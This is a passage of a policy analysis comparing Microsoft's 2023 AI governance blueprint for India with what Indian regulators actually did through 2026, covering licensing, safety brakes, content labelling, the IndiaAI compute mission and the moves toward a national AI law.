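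Microsoft followed the advice itself. The India edition mentions a forthcoming standard, ISO 42001, for how organisations manage AI. In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft reports that products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot have been certified under it. An outside auditor grants the certificate, so it is a better check than self-attestation, but the auditor assesses how the company manages its AI, not whether a product is safe.

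### What Microsoft promised to disclose

In the fourth recommendation, Microsoft promised to publish a report every year on how it governs its AI. Hutson and Crampton (2025), in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, date the first to May 2024. The second came out on 20 June 2025, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* (2025), and Microsoft posted the third on 1 September 2026. Microsoft has therefore kept this promise each year since 2024, with the reports a little over 12 months apart.

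Microsoft reviewed almost 150 sensitive uses of AI in the 11 months to May 2023. It says it reviewed more than 450 in the year to June 2026, nearly a third of which involved AI agents. These figures don't measure how often a review stopped or changed a product, which would be more useful to an outsider.

Microsoft also supports a national registry of high-risk AI systems that anyone could inspect. Each entry would describe in plain language where an organisation uses the system and how it keeps the system safe. The proposal follows the example of Amsterdam's Algorithm Register, which covers the city government's own algorithms. In India, a registry might let a family whose ration card has been cancelled find out whether software had assessed its case. Microsoft does not say who would run the registry or whether private companies would have to register.

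The registry could also undermine the safety brakes. AI that runs a power grid is high-risk by any definition, so it belongs in the registry, but a public description of its safeguards could help an attacker. Microsoft acknowledges a general tension between security and transparency, giving the secrecy of model weights as an example, but does not apply the point to its own registry. It would probably be sensible to publish the existence and purpose of such a system and give the details only to the regulator.

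Microsoft also promises to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to explain what it can and cannot do. "Know your content", the last part of KY3C, would require labels on AI-generated video and audio in important situations, and on some original material altered with AI. Microsoft says this needs new laws. India has since adopted its own labelling rules.

The labels would build on a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. A program that makes an image attaches a signed record of the image's origin, and other software can check the signature. But a screenshot, or a messaging app that compresses the file, can remove the record, and people who make fakes to deceive have no reason to attach one. By 2026 Microsoft was combining these records with watermarks, signals hidden in the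 content itself, which are harder to lose.

### Computing power for researchers

University researchers can seldom afford the computing power that large AI models need, yet Microsoft argues that the public depends on these researchers to study commercial models independently. Both editions of the blueprint support the National AI Research Resource, a proposed American pool of computing power and data. The May edition proposed opening the pool to universities in "allied nations" and did not name India among the partners. The India edition says only "internationally", which would include India but makes the offer vaguer. Access would still depend on a decision by the US government.

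Microsoft describes a shortage of computing power, but the Indian example it added is a draft national data policy that aims to create a large repository of Indian datasets. Data is useful but does not address that shortage, and India later set up a public programme for computing power.

Microsoft also promises researchers more access to its own models and OpenAI's through an API. They could study a model's answers but not its weights, and they would depend on the company whose products they were studying. Microsoft also offers nonprofits free and cheap AI tools, which it says it announced "last week", wording that was accurate in May but remained in the August edition.

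### Partnerships and the Indian projects

The fifth recommendation changed more than the others. Microsoft's May version gave two examples of governments and companies working together, and the Indian version omits both. One was the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand and France launched after a gunman livestreamed his murder of 51 people at two mosques in 2019. The other was the defence of Ukraine, to which Microsoft had given $450 million in money and technology.

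Microsoft gives no reason. Ukraine was a delicate subject for the Indian government, which had abstained from United Nations votes condemning the Russian invasion. The Christchurch Call is harder to explain, because India was one of its first supporters.

Their replacement is Microsoft's work with NASSCOM, India's technology trade association. Microsoft contributed to NASSCOM's responsible AI toolkit and supported its guidelines on generative AI, which identify likely harms and propose duties for the companies involved. Such guidelines can be useful, particularly to small firms without lawyers, but NASSCOM cannot compel anyone to follow them. Microsoft also describes no role for a public body in this work, so it is a strange example of a public-private partnership.

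Some case studies in Part 3 involve the government. Jugalbandi, the WhatsApp chatbot for government programmes, combines ChatGPT with language models from AI4Bharat, a government-backed initiative. Microsoft says the chatbot has given "millions of Indians" better access to services, but it cites no source, and the chatbot had launched only three months earlier.

The project would have been a good test of the ideas in Part 1. If the chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she does not qualify for a pension, she may never apply. The mistake could come from the translation, ChatGPT or an outdated list of programmes, and a different organisation might be responsible for each. Microsoft gives no error rate for any of the ten languages, and does not say whether users learn that they are talking to a machine or how they can complain.

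The sowing app, which Microsoft built with the crop research institute ICRISAT, texts farmers advice on when and how deep to sow and when to apply fertiliser. A farmer who follows bad advice may lose a season's income, and Microsoft does not say who would bear the loss. The reported yield gains came before Microsoft adopted its AI principles in 2018 and opened its Office of Responsible AI in 2019, so they could not be evidence that its governance system works, however well they were measured.

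## How India responded and what it did instead

No Indian minister appears to have answered the paper in public. The press reported it largely in Microsoft's own terms. On 24 August 2023 the news agency IANS sent out a summary of the five recommendations. Telangana Today ran it as *Brad Smith of Microsoft presents five-point blueprint for harnessing India’s AI potential* (2023), and Lokmat Times as *Microsoft's Brad Smith shares 5-point blueprint for India's AI opportunity* (2023). Jose (2023) based *Microsoft Releases a Five-Point Blueprint For India’s AI Governance* on Smith's blog post. The third point in the IANS summary, "develop a broader legal and regulatory framework", does not mention a licence.

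Some outlets did notice the licences. The Northlines, a Jammu newspaper, opened with the regulatory architecture and reported that Microsoft wanted a licensing regime for powerful models, though it quoted nobody outside the company. The technology policy site MediaNama put "Licensing For Credibility" in its headline. The environmental research trust ATREE lists the article on its website as *Microsoft’s Blueprint For AI Governance In India*. A Digital Watch digest, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith shares blueprint for India’s AI governance*, said that Microsoft supported the Digital India Act and had praised it, but Microsoft's paper only describes the act.

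Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, said the same day that consultation on the Digital India Act would begin soon. His ministry had been promising the act since March, so the announcement does not seem to have been a reply to Microsoft.

Indian civil society published almost nothing about the paper. A company's proposals have no legal force, and digital rights groups had a new data protection law to deal with that month.

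### The Observer Research Foundation roundtable

The India edition is most visible in the work of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a large think tank in Delhi. On 23 November 2023, ORF brought together 25 people from business, think tanks and universities to discuss AI governance. Ashutosh Chadha of Microsoft was one of six lead speakers, and another came from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association to which Microsoft belongs. The list of participants includes no Indian official.

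Sharma (2023) wrote up the discussion with three ORF researchers in *AI Governance in India*. They mention the India edition alongside NITI Aayog's national strategy in a paragraph on India's existing initiatives, which is generous treatment for a company's paper. They write that a "stringent" KY3C framework could reduce some AI risks. They do not credit Microsoft there, but Microsoft coined the term, so it almost certainly came from the blueprint or from someone who had read it.

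They then recommend that a nodal agency, or single lead body, license "AI technology and service providers", and that all AI developers be required to use licensed providers. Microsoft had proposed licences only for frontier models and certain data centres. Under ORF's version, the Bengaluru start-up with the loan adviser and the laboratory training a small Hindi and Tamil model would both have to use a licensed provider. The term "AI technology" could also cover almost any product.

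The ORF paper draws on an Indian precedent, MeitY's "empanelment" of cloud companies, which must meet a baseline standard before they sell to government departments. A rule for every developer in the country would go much further, and companies already on the government's list, including Microsoft, would have a head start.

The recommendations conflict with one another. "Governing AI: A Blueprint for India" says that India may not need new laws, but licensing AI suppliers would require one, because the Indian constitution allows the state to restrict a trade only by law and no existing act provides for such licensing. The paper also calls for protecting developers who have little money, who would be the first to suffer if licensed computing cost more. Perhaps the recommendations were collected from people who disagreed.

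The write-up shows that Microsoft's vocabulary had reached policy circles in Delhi within three months, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft persuaded anyone. It does not attribute views to speakers, so Chadha may have argued for the broader licence, opposed it or never raised it. It also recommends "precision regulation", a slogan that IBM, which opposed licensing, has used since 2020. There is no sign that the government acted on the recommendation.

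### What companies and activists wanted

A year later there was still little demand for a new law. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars for *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India. None of the industry representatives supported a standalone AI law. Most companies preferred to regulate themselves, with additional rules for high-risk uses.

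This does not quite contradict Microsoft, because India could have introduced the licences Microsoft wanted by amending an existing act. Mohanty and Sahu list Microsoft's call for new laws on highly capable models among the companies' proposals, next to Google's preference for rules about particular uses. Seventeen anonymous interviews are also a small sample, and Mohanty and Sahu do not say how many interviewees came from industry. Still, if licensing had strong support among Indian companies, the interviews would probably show some sign of it.

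One founder said that India's advantage lies in the application layer and that regulation should reflect this. Microsoft's plan did so fairly well, because it left applications to existing law. Few Indian companies had much to fear from a licence for frontier models or any reason to campaign for one.

Some activists distrusted industry's lobbying for self-regulation. One scholar called the claim that rules stifle innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits incumbents. That criticism applies less to the India edition than to the industry, since Microsoft asked for binding rules in it. Another activist wanted immediate action on the government's own use of AI, including a review of public procurement. This was close to the American version of Microsoft's first recommendation, which the company had weakened for India. But most of the civil-society interviewees agreed that India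 should not pass a comprehensive law yet.

### Two weeks of required permission

India came closest to requiring licences for AI models in March 2024, though not in a way Microsoft had suggested. On 1 March MeitY issued an advisory, effective immediately, telling companies to get the government's permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still under testing. A week earlier the ministry had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer about the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

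Start-up founders and investors protested, and Chandrasekhar said within days that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to warn users that such models might be wrong. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory reflected another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea.

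The advisory resembled Microsoft's scheme only in requiring permission. Microsoft wanted to license unusually capable models, but the advisory applied to unreliable ones, which included nearly every model in 2024. It also set no test for approval and no deadline for the government to respond. The India edition left some of the same gaps, but Microsoft proposed settling the requirements before anyone had to apply. The episode probably made it harder to win support for any later proposal for prior approval.

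The Digital India Act stalled. By late 2024 MeitY was considering amending the Information Technology Act instead, because that would take less time than passing a new statute. Chandrasekhar, the bill's main advocate, had also lost in the 2024 general election and left the government.

### The guidelines of November 2025

On 5 November 2025, the government set out its general position in MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*. A subcommittee had published a draft in January, which drew more than 2,500 submissions, and a new committee then rewrote it.

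The committee found that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage. India would regulate applications through each sector's authorities and leave the underlying technology unregulated. The committee said regulators should avoid mandatory approvals and licensing conditions "unless deemed necessary". It therefore agreed with Microsoft about the application layer but rejected its plan for the model and data centre layers, at least for now.

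The committee also gave the kind of Indian example that Microsoft's paper lacked, showing how existing law applies to AI and where it may fall short. Indian law forbids using prenatal scans to find out the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls. AI that reads scans could be misused for this purpose, so the committee wanted the law reviewed to see whether it needs amending.

The committee's advice on loss of control overlaps with Microsoft's proposal for safety brakes. The committee recommends human oversight, particularly in critical infrastructure, and circuit breakers or automated checks where a system acts too fast for people to follow. Its example is high-speed share trading, which Microsoft's criteria would probably not cover. The Indian advice is broader in that respect, but it doesn't specify which systems must have a brake or set a penalty for leaving one out.

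MeitY's committee proposed three bodies to carry this out. An AI Governance Group, drawn from ministries and regulators, would coordinate policy, and a committee of technical and policy experts would advise it. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had recently set up, would test systems and draft standards. None of the three would issue licences. MeitY's committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report failures without being punished for them.

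The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in The Wire that it had asked during the consultations for binding duties on high-risk AI and stronger protection against surveillance. The committee chose mainly voluntary measures. Microsoft's 2023 paper was closer to the foundation's position on binding duties than to the government's.

It is unclear whether the blueprint influenced the committee. The committee describes companies working at different layers of "the technology stack (data center, models, applications)", the same three layers that Microsoft had picked out for regulation. But engineers everywhere talk about the stack, and the committee used the idea to ask for more transparency, not to assign licences. It also took its seven guiding principles from a Reserve Bank of India committee, as it acknowledged. Two members had connections to Microsoft: Debjani Ghosh had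 led NASSCOM when it worked with the company on responsible AI, and Kalika Bali had spent many years at its research laboratory in Bengaluru. These connections show little more than that Microsoft's ideas could easily have reached the committee.

### Rules for synthetic content

India was much stricter about deepfakes. The issue became urgent in November 2023, when a faked video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread online. In February 2026 the government amended its rules for online platforms to cover AI-made or AI-altered material that looks real. According to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), platforms must remove such content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. The rules exempt routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work.

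In July, the government told Parliament that permitted AI content must carry a clear label and traceable metadata (ANI, *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, 2026). A platform that does not comply loses its safe harbour from liability. The government would not say whether chatbots qualify for safe harbour, which it said depends on what the service does.

"Know your content" is the part of Microsoft's paper that comes closest to being Indian law. India's labelling rule is stricter, since Microsoft wanted labels only in "important scenarios". The government has also proposed that labels stay visible for as long as a video plays. A visible label is more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot, but a forger can still crop it out.

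### Public computing power and the 2026 summit

Microsoft had suggested that Indian researchers might get access to an American pool of computing power, but India built its own. The government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about $1.3 billion over five years, and by August 2025 the mission was offering 38,231 AI chips at subsidised rates. In theory, that is enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. But the chips are of several types and belong to several suppliers, and many users share them, so it would be hard to use them all to train one model.

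The mission also supports four start-ups building Indian foundation models. It covers up to a quarter of their computing costs, and 60% of that support is equity. If India ever licenses models, the government may have to assess companies it partly owns.

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration, which was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Leading developers also promised to improve testing of their models in languages other than English. This commitment addresses one weakness in Smith's aviation comparison. The summit did not create a system for countries to recognise one another's safety certificates.

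### India reconsiders a law

As late as 19 December 2025, the government told the upper house of Parliament that it did not need a single AI law, but it dropped that position about six months later.

In April 2026, officials told Aryan (*Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026) that a newly formed AI Governance and Economic Group was expected to push for a unified legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India. The group was the coordinating body that the 2025 committee had proposed, with economic policy added to its job. Under the plan, India would claim authority over a foreign model that a company serves from Singapore, a case Microsoft had left open, but it is unclear how India would enforce this.

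S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said on 3 July that it was probably time to consider separate legislation. Two weeks later, in an interview reported in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he said the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". He was presumably referring to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. If so, the American government's intervention did more to reopen the question of a law than three years of papers about licensing had done.

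On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes. He wanted industry to take primary responsibility for the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he said that the risks now warranted a law. He also urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports. This proposal resembles the international framework Smith had proposed, but is less ambitious.

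MeitY's consultation paper is late. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (6 December 2026) links the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. That is a reasonable excuse for a few weeks, but advanced models will keep developing, and if the ministry waits for them to stop changing, it will not publish anything.

On 30 October 2026, the telecom regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*).

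### The five recommendations and the outcome

The table compares Microsoft's recommendations with Indian policy as of early December 2026. A match does not mean that India followed Microsoft. For example, Vaishnaw had ruled out an AI law months before the India edition appeared, and the labelling rules had a domestic cause.

| Microsoft's recommendation | Outcome | What India did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build on existing safety frameworks | Partly adopted | Recommended an Indian risk framework and voluntary standards, but no general requirement for government suppliers |
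| 2. Safety brakes for critical infrastructure | Partly adopted | Advised human oversight and circuit breakers, without a binding duty |
| 3. Existing law for applications | Adopted | Left enforcement to the regulators of each sector |
| 3. Licences for highly capable models and data centres | Not adopted | Briefly required permission for some models, then advised regulators against licensing |
| 4. Transparency and access for researchers | Partly adopted | Required labels and subsidised computing power, but created no public registry of high-risk systems |
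| 5. Public-private partnerships | Adopted | Worked with private chip suppliers and model developers |

The last row is the least informative because its recommendation was so general that almost any joint project would satisfy it. The row on licences could still change, since Vaishnaw has not said what the new law would require.

### Microsoft's later message to India

Microsoft made its biggest announcement in India since 2023 on 9 December 2025, after Satya Nadella met Modi. The company said it would invest US$17.5 billion over four years in data centres, training and its Indian operations, its largest investment in Asia. If India later required licences for data centres, the requirement could now delay Microsoft's own projects as well as those of its smaller rivals.

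Microsoft has also returned to the subject of critical infrastructure, this time as a supplier. domain-b's *Microsoft Unveils New Governance Framework to Bolster India’s Critical Infrastructure Partnership* describes the company's commitments to its customers to protect essential services such as energy and healthcare, and a customer council under Puneet Chandok, who runs Microsoft in India.

Microsoft's Indian customers have a particular reason to care about reliability. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The 2023 safety-brake proposal would have given data centre operators a second means of shutting off the AI that runs a power grid. The Nayara case shows that a foreign operator may cut off an Indian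 company for reasons unrelated to safety, a risk the India edition does not discuss.

At the February 2026 summit, Microsoft said it was on pace to spend $50 billion by the end of the decade on bringing AI to the Global South. Its five-part programme covered infrastructure, skills, AI that works in more languages, local projects, and better measurement of how widely people use AI, but it did not include licensing.
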